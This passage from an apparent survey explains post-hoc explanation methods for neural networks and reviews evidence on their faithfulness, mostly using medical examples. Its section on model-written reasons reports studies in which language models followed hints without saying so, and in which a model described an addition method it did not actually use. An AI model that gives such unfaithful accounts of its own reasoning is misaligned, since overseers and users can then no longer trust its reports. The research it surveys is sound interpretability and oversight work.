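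Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no list of patches will explain the label. A weighted sum may also fit badly if the score changes in complicated ways even close to the input, though the user can measure the fit on the altered copies.

### SHAP: dividing up the score

LIME's shares of 0.50 and 0.40 add up to 0.90, although the opacity and the marker raised the risk by only 0.80. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method whose shares add up exactly. It uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players that comes from game theory. SHAP divides the difference between this score and a baseline score among the features, according to how much each contributed.

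The method computes the shares by starting with neither feature and adding them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the rise in risk when it is added. This credit depends on the order, so the method averages it over both orders.

| Order | Opacity adds | Marker adds | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity, then marker | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Marker, then opacity | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 |
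| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Whichever feature arrives last gets the extra 0.30 that the two produce only in combination. Averaging splits this extra equally.

For *M* features, the share of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when only the features in *S* are known. The factor in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

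Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one share per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the shares and the baseline must sum to the output, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also found that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if it uses particular weights, which are largest for copies that keep almost all or almost none of the parts. With 15 parts, a copy that keeps one gets about 1,700 times as much weight as a copy that keeps seven.

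The shares also depend on the choice of baseline. In the calculation above, the baseline was an X-ray with neither feature, but SHAP usually uses the network's average output over a set of comparison cases. For example, the comparison patients might all lack an opacity, while some of their X-rays come from portable scanners.

| Comparison patients with the marker | Baseline risk | Opacity's share | Marker's share |
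|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| half | 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| all | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |

In an intensive care unit that uses only portable scanners, the marker does not distinguish this patient from the others, so it gets no share. The network and the X-ray are the same in every row. A doctor who asks why this patient's risk is higher than a healthy outpatient's should get a different answer from one who asks why it is higher than that of the patient in the next bed. But a doctor who sees only the shares may not know which comparison produced them.

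When features are related, an explanation also depends on how the software averages over unknown features. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common ways to do this. Suppose another network ignores the marker and gives 0.90 with an opacity and 0.10 without. Half the comparison patients have both features and half have neither, so the average output is 0.50. For a patient with both features, the output is 0.40 above that average. If the software fills in an unknown opacity from patients chosen at random, the marker gets a share of zero. If it uses only patients who also have the marker, the marker gets 0.20, half of the rise, because it predicts the opacity. The first method describes what the network uses, while the second also counts what a feature reveals about the others.

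### Gradients and heat maps

LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's outputs. Someone who has the weights can instead compute the gradient of the score, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers, much as in training, but keeps the weights fixed. The result can be shown as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

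The effect of slightly changing an input can be a poor guide to what produced the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this with a simple function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In a medical version of their example, a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the density of an opacity goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If a patient's opacity has a density of 2, making it slightly denser or fainter doesn't change the score, so the gradient with respect to density is zero even though the whole score is due to the opacity.

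Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a baseline *x*′ and the actual input *x*. The share of pixel *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × the average of ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* along the straight line from *x*′ to *x*,

where *F* is the network's score. In the density example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the opacity a share of 1. As with SHAP, the shares always sum to the difference between the score and the baseline score.

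Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. If a score equals the smaller of two measurements, 1 and 3, and the baseline sets both to zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the measurement of 1, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

For images, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black baseline because it shows no objects. But its method, integrated gradients, multiplies each pixel's average gradient between the baseline and the image by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a completely black pixel always gets no credit for the prediction. This could matter for chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung can leave a dark, air-filled gap. Any fully black pixels in that gap would get no credit even if the network depended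 on them.

Integrated gradients, applied to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, highlighted a few pixels that seemed to be lesions in the retina. The edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network was detecting the lesions' boundaries.

Saliency maps show fine detail, but some versions look nearly the same whichever category one asks about. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give the example of a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the maps for "cat" and for "dog" were very similar. Their own method produces a coarser map of the regions that support a chosen category. It uses a late layer of the network, in which the numbers form many grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM takes two steps:

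1. For each grid *Aₖ*, average the gradient of the category's score over all the cells. The result, α*ₖ*, measures how much that pattern raises the score.
2. Add up the grids cell by cell, each multiplied by its α*ₖ*, set negative totals to zero, and stretch the result over the image.

CheXNet's heat maps came from an older version of this method, which uses the last layer's weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₀₂₄ in place of α*ₖ* and works only for networks of a particular design.

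In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel image. A doctor who sees a bright area over the lower left lung can tell roughly where the supporting evidence is, but not what the network detected there. Because of the second step, the map also omits anything that counted against pneumonia.

### Counterfactual explanations

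A patient or loan applicant may care less about shares than about what would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose telling that person the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output. If the pneumonia network flags risks above 0.5, one explanation is "without the marker, the risk would have been 0.40 and the network would not have flagged this X-ray". Removing the opacity instead would also have prevented the flag, so one output can have several counterfactual explanations.

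To find one, software holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input *x*′ to make

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

as small as possible. Here *y*′ is the score the user asks about, and *d* measures how far the altered input is from the original. Raising λ step by step forces the score closer to *y*′. Starting the search from several random points can yield different explanations.

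The distance measure largely determines which explanation the search finds. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results. If body temperature typically varies by half a degree and age by ten years, a change of one degree counts as much as one of twenty years. This distance also tends to give explanations that change only one or two features, which people find easier to understand.

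The method was tested on a small network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements, to find what changes to a woman's measurements would have brought her score to about 0.5. For one woman, the answer was an insulin level of 154.3. For another, it was a blood glucose of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. These answers describe the network. A woman who changed her insulin level would not necessarily change her risk of diabetes, because the search treats the measurements as independent, whereas in the body they affect one another.

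Another network predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race, coded as 0 or 1. The search for counterfactuals produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4, until it was restricted to 0 and 1. The explanations for the two Black students then changed both their exam score and their race, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. The explanations for the three white students did not include race, even though the same network made their predictions. So a feature may affect an output even if the output's counterfactual explanation leaves it out.

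The smallest change to an image that alters its label is often a set of tiny, scattered differences that people can barely see. It would be useless to tell a doctor that the diagnosis would change if thousands of pixels were slightly brighter. Developers therefore have to restrict the search to realistic images, which is much harder than keeping an age or a blood test result within a normal range.

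### Model-written rationales

A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer, either before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, or afterwards when someone asks. The model computes its answer partly from any reasoning it has already written, but reasons written afterwards can't have influenced the answer. In both cases, the written reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) say in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether models' answers are faithful to the reasoning they provide.

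A language model can also put another method's explanation into words. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for diabetes. A conventional classifier makes the prediction, and LIME assigns each input feature a share of it. A language model then rewrites these shares as text for doctors, using passages from a medical reference work.

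The language model also makes its own prediction from the patient's data and gives reasons for it. The system shows these reasons only if the prediction matches the classifier's, which happened for 82 per cent of test patients. This rule screens out some mistakes. But two models can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, so the language model's reasons don't explain how the classifier reached its prediction.

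### Looking inside the network

Concept probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing all start from the numbers that a network computes between input and output.

A concept probe tests whether a network's internal numbers carry information about a concept that a person has named. Zech and colleagues found that X-rays reveal which hospital system they came from, and a probe could show whether the pneumonia network had extracted this information. A developer would run the network on X-rays from both systems, record the 1,024 numbers before the last layer, and train a simple classifier to identify the hospital system from them. If the classifier can do this, she can shift the numbers in the direction it associates with one system and see whether the pneumonia score changes.

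A probe finds only what someone thought to test for. Examining the network's artificial neurons directly would be more open-ended, but one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025, *Circuit Tracing*).

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of internal numbers *x* as a combination of a great many learned features, of which only a few are active at a time. Training minimises

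‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …),

where *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x* and the *z*'s are the strengths of the learned features. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features at once. People or other language models then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to the output. Circuit tracing tries to show this for language models, whose layers have two main parts. Attention moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each word. Circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of biological cells, explains that a transcoder learns to reproduce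 the MLP's output from the MLP's input, while a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input.

Ameisen and colleagues then run the model on one text and hold its attention patterns fixed. This makes each learned feature's input an exact sum of contributions from earlier features and words. A contribution is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight of the connection, so a feature of strength 2 with a connection weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. They draw the contributions as arrows in an "attribution graph" and delete the parts that barely affect the output.

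For example, a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for writing each word's first letter, to a feature for writing "DAG".

The graph describes a stand-in for the model, in which the MLPs have been replaced. On a set of moderately difficult texts, a small language model's stand-in predicted the same next word as the original only half the time, so the researchers add correction terms for each text they study to make the outputs match exactly. The stand-in could still work differently inside, so they also change a feature and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. The results mostly agreed with the predictions. Since the attention patterns stay fixed, the graph can't show why the model moved information from one word to another.

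*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), by the same team at the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced software for models with public weights and said the graphs it produces "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to one that generates images.

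Reading the graphs still takes considerable work, because even after deletion a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. In the work on images and text, human experts picked out the final circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group and label features with less human labour.

### The same methods on a flagged comment

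Suppose a platform flags comments that score above 0.7 for hate speech, and the comment "Calling refugees parasites is shameful" scores 0.85. Without the word "parasites" it would score 0.15, without "refugees" 0.45, and without both 0.05. Removing any of the other words makes no difference. SHAP, with missing words as the baseline, would highlight the comment like this:

> Calling **refugees** (+0.25) **parasites** (+0.55) is shameful.

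With the same weights as in the X-ray example, LIME would highlight the same words at +0.30 and +0.60. Integrated gradients would also give each word a share. It would compare the comment with a baseline in which the numbers representing every word are zero, and add up the shares of each word's numbers.

Suppose a platform's classifier flags a comment that condemns calling refugees "parasites". A counterfactual explanation would be that the platform would not have flagged the comment without the word "parasites". If the classifier is a language model, it might write that the comment "dehumanises refugees", which sounds reasonable but leaves out that the author is condemning the insult. Circuit tracing might find one feature for insults against groups and another for reported speech, and show how much each contributed to the decision.

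From the highlighted words, a moderator can see that "shameful" got no share, so the author's condemnation did nothing to lower the score.

Highlighting can also reveal a fault in the whole classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of new messages. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly found that the name "charles" contributed to a classifier's prediction that a question had a yes-or-no answer.

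### Access and cost

| Method | What the user needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | Often thousands of runs of the classifier |
| SHAP | Outputs and a set of comparison cases | Doubles with each extra feature if exact; software usually takes a sample |
| Plain gradient | Weights | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
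| Grad-CAM | Weights | One run forwards and part of one backwards |
| Counterfactual explanation | Weights for a fast search; outputs for trial and error | A few runs for a short text, many for a large input |
| Model-written rationale | A language model that answers questions | A few extra sentences of output |
| Concept probe | Internal numbers and labelled examples | A short training run for each concept |
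| Sparse autoencoder or circuit tracing | Weights and internal numbers | Expensive training once, then expert time to interpret the results |

The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of features. Calculating exact Shapley values for the 46 features in the old pneumonia data would require the model's average output for 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, combinations of features. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for a deep image network. Current hardware is much faster, but running a model several thousand times per post instead of once would still add noticeably to the computing needs of a platform that labels millions of posts a day.

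The step in circuit tracing that takes the most computing is training the transcoders, which happens before anyone asks a question about the model. The transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million learned features. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* works only on models for which someone has already trained transcoders, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training them.

Whether someone can produce an explanation depends on their access to the model. A hospital that sends X-rays to a company's server and gets back scores can run LIME, but only the company can run Grad-CAM. Someone whose post was demoted usually has even less access, because they can't submit thousands of altered copies and may never see a score.

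## Do post-hoc explanations show what the model actually did?

The invented network in the previous section assigned a pneumonia risk of 0.90 to an X-ray with a lung opacity and a portable-scanner marker. SHAP attributed 0.45 of the rise above the baseline to the opacity and 0.35 to the marker. Suppose a second network assigns this X-ray the same risk but responds differently when someone edits the image.

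| Lung opacity | Marker | Risk, first network | Risk, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| no | yes | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the second network, the opacity always adds 0.45 and the marker always adds 0.35, so the Shapley shares are again 0.45 and 0.35. But if the hospital diagnoses pneumonia whenever the risk is above 0.5, deleting the marker reverses only the first network's diagnosis. The first network's risk falls to 0.40, while the second's falls to 0.55. A doctor who thinks the marker is irrelevant needs to know whether deleting it would change the diagnosis, and she can't learn that from the shares.

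Many other networks would get the same shares. If the top and bottom rows stay the same, the shares are 0.45 and 0.35 whenever the risk with only the opacity is 0.10 higher than the risk with only the marker. The shares determine the difference between these two risks, but not what either risk is.

SHAP's shares are faithful in the sense that they match what each network computed, averaged over the two orders of adding features, but the doctor's question is a different one. LIME happens to do better in this case. With the weights used earlier, its formulas put the risk without the marker at 0.47 for the first network and 0.55 for the second, each on the correct side of the threshold. The simplest way to answer the doctor's question, though, is to delete the marker and run the network again.

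### An impossibility theorem

The two networks illustrate a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves.

The theorem covers every feature attribution that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the features' shares add up to the difference between this output and the baseline. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of separate parts, its explanation is the sum of the parts' explanations. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

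A single feature is enough to illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose a score depends only on the density of an opacity, and five comparison patients have densities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Density | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A patient whose opacity has a density of 3 scores 0.7 in both models. The baseline is 0.5 in both, so every complete method must give the density a share of 0.2. Yet a denser opacity would raise the score to 0.9 in model A and lower it to 0.5 in model B. Someone who sees only the share of 0.2 can't tell whether a denser opacity would raise or lower the score.

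The general proof constructs such pairs by changing a model's behaviour near the input, then changing it elsewhere to compensate, so that the average score and the share stay the same. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features.

"No better than guessing" has an exact meaning here. Take any rule for deciding from the shares whether a model has some behaviour. Suppose the rule recognises at least a fraction *s* of the models that have it, and correctly clears at least a fraction *t* of those that don't, however unfavourable the model. Then

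*s* + *t* ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already achieves a sum of 1.

This result covers the worst case, and attribution methods might be more reliable on real networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran tests on eight datasets, in which SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on inputs altered to answer that question. This simple approach can outperform much more complicated attribution methods, and it would settle the case of the two networks in one run.

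### What can one explanation reveal about other patients?

Günther and colleagues conjecture that if a model has a useful local explanation for every input, the model must already be simple. Their conjecture also covers plain gradients and counterfactual explanations.

To make "useful" precise, they start with all the models that a person considers possible. She learns that the patient's score is 0.90 and discards every model that would have given a different score. Then she sees the explanation and discards every model that would have received a different one. The explanation is informative if this second step leaves a less complex set of models:

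*R*(models with this score and this explanation) < *R*(models with this score).

*R* is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best-fitting model in a set can match coin-toss labels on random data points. If the remaining models can still fit random labels as well as before, the person has learned nothing substantial about how the model treats other patients.

Under this definition, an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still worthless. For example, "The score was 0.90 because the model computed 0.90" is true, but it is consistent with every way the model could have reached that score.

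Gradients turn out to be uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Suppose someone adds a tiny ripple to a score *f*(*x*), such as

0.001 × sin(10,000(*x* − *x*₀)).

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope at *x*₀ by 10. The slope is therefore no guide to the score elsewhere. Gradients become informative if there are limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change.

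The other methods follow the same pattern. SHAP is informative for decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no questions) only if the number of successive questions is limited. A counterfactual explanation is informative even for very complex models if it is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different label, because every closer input must then have the same label as the patient. But practical software only looks for some nearby input with a different label, which is much less informative.

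A developer could fix this by attaching a guarantee to each explanation, such as that it would change only slightly for any X-ray within a stated distance of the original. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such a guarantee, or some assurance that the model is simple, people can't deduce anything tangible from current local explanations.

That conclusion is right about other patients but too sweeping about this one. "Without the marker, the risk would have been 0.40" correctly describes what the first network does with one edited X-ray, which is useful to know even if it applies to no other patient. Günther and colleagues reply that no one can judge an explanation method from isolated cases, which is fair for a regulator choosing a method but less so for a doctor treating one patient. It is also unclear how far the results apply to real networks. The researchers note that image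 classifiers whose slopes change only slowly can be quite accurate, and they don't yet have a way to measure how much information an explanation carries.

### Scrambling the network

Proofs show what can go wrong, while experiments show what does. If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, then destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this in two ways:

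- **Random weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Then they compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

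The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, but those from guided backpropagation did not. Guided backpropagation works like a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Its maps, and those of a hybrid of it and Grad-CAM, barely changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that traces the outlines in a picture.

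After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. But the division into pixels that counted for or against the label became unrelated to the original almost at once. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

Later work made the verdict on particular methods less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. A likely reason is that when a picture contains a single object, a map of its outlines looks much the same as a map of the evidence. The study did not dispute that a map that doesn't depend on the model shouldn't be used to explain it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*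 (July 2026) still recommended that researchers report at least one randomisation check, along with one measure each of faithfulness and stability.

Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the weights somehow. A gentler experiment, in *Signal or noise?*, raises more doubt. It examined networks that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained the same design on the same data from different random starting points. All the networks performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The average was little higher, at 0.57, for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts of the recording should matter.

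The maps may have been accurate despite these figures, because the networks may have reached the same answers in different ways. But it would be risky to treat one network's map as a discovery about which parts of a heartbeat indicate disease.

### When two methods disagree

People often run several explanation methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

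The data scientists cared most about which features came out on top, and usually looked at the first five or ten. The researchers turned this into a measure:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) ÷ *k*.

If two methods share three of their top five features, their agreement is 0.6. Most of the data scientists also objected when two methods ranked the same features differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

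The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as the different LIME and SHAP shares for the first network show. Nearly all the data scientists understood that such numbers aren't comparable, but they expected the methods to agree at least on which features mattered most. When the methods disagreed on that too, the data scientists had no principled way to choose between them.

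*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. Developers can then set how much disagreement they will accept. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness. In the example of the five densities, every complete method gives a share of 0.2, but none shows what a denser opacity would do.

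### Where, but not why

Chest X-rays allow a different test, because radiologists can mark where the disease is. In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues compared maps from eight saliency methods with these markings. They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how well its bright pixels matched the marked area.

| Disease | Saliency methods | Network trained to locate the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
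| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

The researchers also checked whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and whether the maps stayed similar after retraining or with a different network design. Each of the eight methods failed at least one of the checks. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared how well seven methods and radiologists located ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap for Grad-CAM was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes.

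These maps can disagree with radiologists and still be faithful to the network. If a network relies on a marker in the corner of the image, a faithful map will highlight the corner and miss the lung. A low score may therefore come from the method or from the network, and the comparison with radiologists cannot distinguish the two. It does show that a doctor shouldn't use these maps to find the disease.

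A good match doesn't prove that the network used the right evidence, either. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam make this point in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Suppose a heat map highlights the lower left lung of a patient with pneumonia. That region contains the opacity, but also part of the outline of the heart and perhaps a texture from the scanner. The map doesn't show which of these affected the network's output, or why. A doctor will tend to assume that the network used the same evidence she would have used, so the map may falsely reassure her.

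The same gap appears in electrocardiograms. According to *Signal or noise?*, a map that highlights the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat, might reflect its height, shape or timing. A cardiologist would draw different conclusions from each.

Highlighting in an apparently irrelevant place can mislead too. Suppose a network measures the brightness of the lung, which increases with both infection and the scanner's exposure setting. It also measures the brightness of an empty corner, which increases only with exposure. Subtracting the corner's brightness from the lung's gives a clearer sign of infection, so the corner improves the network's prediction even though it has no statistical connection with the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations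 all assign importance to suppressors.

That paper treats this as a defect because many people use the methods to find features related to the disease. The highlighted corner is still an accurate description of the network, but a doctor who sees it would be wrong to conclude either that the corner is a symptom or that the network is cheating.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam conclude that doctors should not rely on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a better reason to trust a model. They still think the methods can help developers find faults.

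### "Ersatz understanding"

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Boris Babic and colleagues point out that a post-hoc explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the original model. The reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the output. People who read these explanations may think they understand the black box when they only understand the imitation, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They would rather regulators require good clinical trials than explanations.

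Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, argue that if the second model were known to be completely faithful, people could read it, and the first model would no longer be a black box. So if the first model is still a black box, the second must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would stop trying to explain black boxes to users and have experts verify the outputs instead.

An explanation can be accurate about one aspect of a model without reproducing the rest. The dilemma arises only if faithfulness is treated as all or nothing. "Deleting the marker lowers the risk to 0.55" is a complete and correct answer to one question about the second network, and anyone with access to the network can check it in a single run. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to gradients, because software computes them from the network's own weights rather than from an imitation of the network.

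Babic and colleagues are right that a reader usually can't tell a good explanation from a bad one by looking at it. People can also manipulate explanations to make a model look more acceptable than it is, so an auditor shouldn't depend on the explanations a company chooses to supply.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Model-written rationales carry an even greater risk of giving readers a false sense of understanding, because they read like a person's account of her own thinking. Researchers can test whether a rationale is faithful by changing the input and checking whether the written reasons change accordingly.

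In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' rationales mention what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had changed its answer, so a faithful rationale would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The remaining rationales argued for the hinted answer as though the model had worked it out from the question.

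*Walk the Talk?* (Katie Matton and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on medical exam questions. The researchers had a language model rewrite the questions with one piece of information changed, such as a symptom or a detail of the patient's history. They measured how much each change affected the answers of the models under test, then compared these effects with the information cited in the models' explanations. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer, so a doctor who read one might check the wrong part of the patient's record.

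METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defended written reasoning later in 2025. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, so the hint experiments may show rationales at their least reliable. When METR used clues too complicated to exploit without working through several steps, the models almost always wrote the steps down. So written reasoning is probably better evidence on long problems than on quick judgements, such as whether a short comment is hateful. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

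Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanation of its answer with its internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and circuit tracing showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that determined its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. That method is correct and presumably appeared many times in the model's training data, but the circuit tracing did not show the model using it.

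### Features and circuits

One of the better medical examples also comes from circuit tracing. Lindsey and colleagues told the same model about a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked it for one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained learned features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the question had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested a symptom that fits a different disease.

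This is stronger evidence than a written rationale, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change. But they chose cases that illustrated the method well. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Results on sparse autoencoders, which extract similar features, have been less encouraging. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the scrambling test by training autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated scoring system rated their features about as interpretable as those from trained models. So a feature with a clear label, such as "legal terms", may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

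The features also vary from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points, and only about 30 per cent of the features in a large autoencoder recurred across runs. That makes it hard to regard the features as the model's own concepts, though different sets could still be useful for different purposes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using autoencoder features to detect harmful requests to a language model and reported in March 2025 that simple probes worked better. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

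### Explanations as hypotheses

Despite these failures, post-hoc tools have helped people find real faults. DeGrave and colleagues used such tools to find that COVID-19 networks relied on the side markers in X-rays. Their saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs but also the markers and the edges of the images. They also trained a separate network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked like positive ones, and it altered the markers too.

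Neither result proved that the classifiers used the markers. The researchers proved it by swapping the markers between images. But an X-ray contains many details they could have swapped, and the maps helped them choose which ones to try.

The case also fits the complaint that a heat map shows which region a network relies on but not why. A highlighted lung is ambiguous because it contains both good and bad evidence, while a highlighted corner is immediately suspicious because it contains nothing about the patient's lungs. Heat maps may therefore be more useful for exposing reliance on the wrong region than for confirming that a network uses the right region for the right reason. Someone still has to test the corner's role, because it might be a harmless suppressor.

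Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, propose making this the normal procedure. In their view, a heat map is only a measurement, while an explanation is a plain-language hypothesis about what the model does. The hypothesis should be specific enough that an experiment could prove it wrong.

The researchers tried this on a published model that estimates the risk from bowel cancer using microscope images of tissue. Earlier analyses of the model suggested that disorganised tumours and tumour cells invading fat raise the score, while healthy-looking tissue and immune cells lower it. They built a viewer that lets a person slide a small window across the tissue and watch the score change as new tissue comes into view.

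| What came into view | Predicted effect on the score | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | lower | higher, as in many other places |
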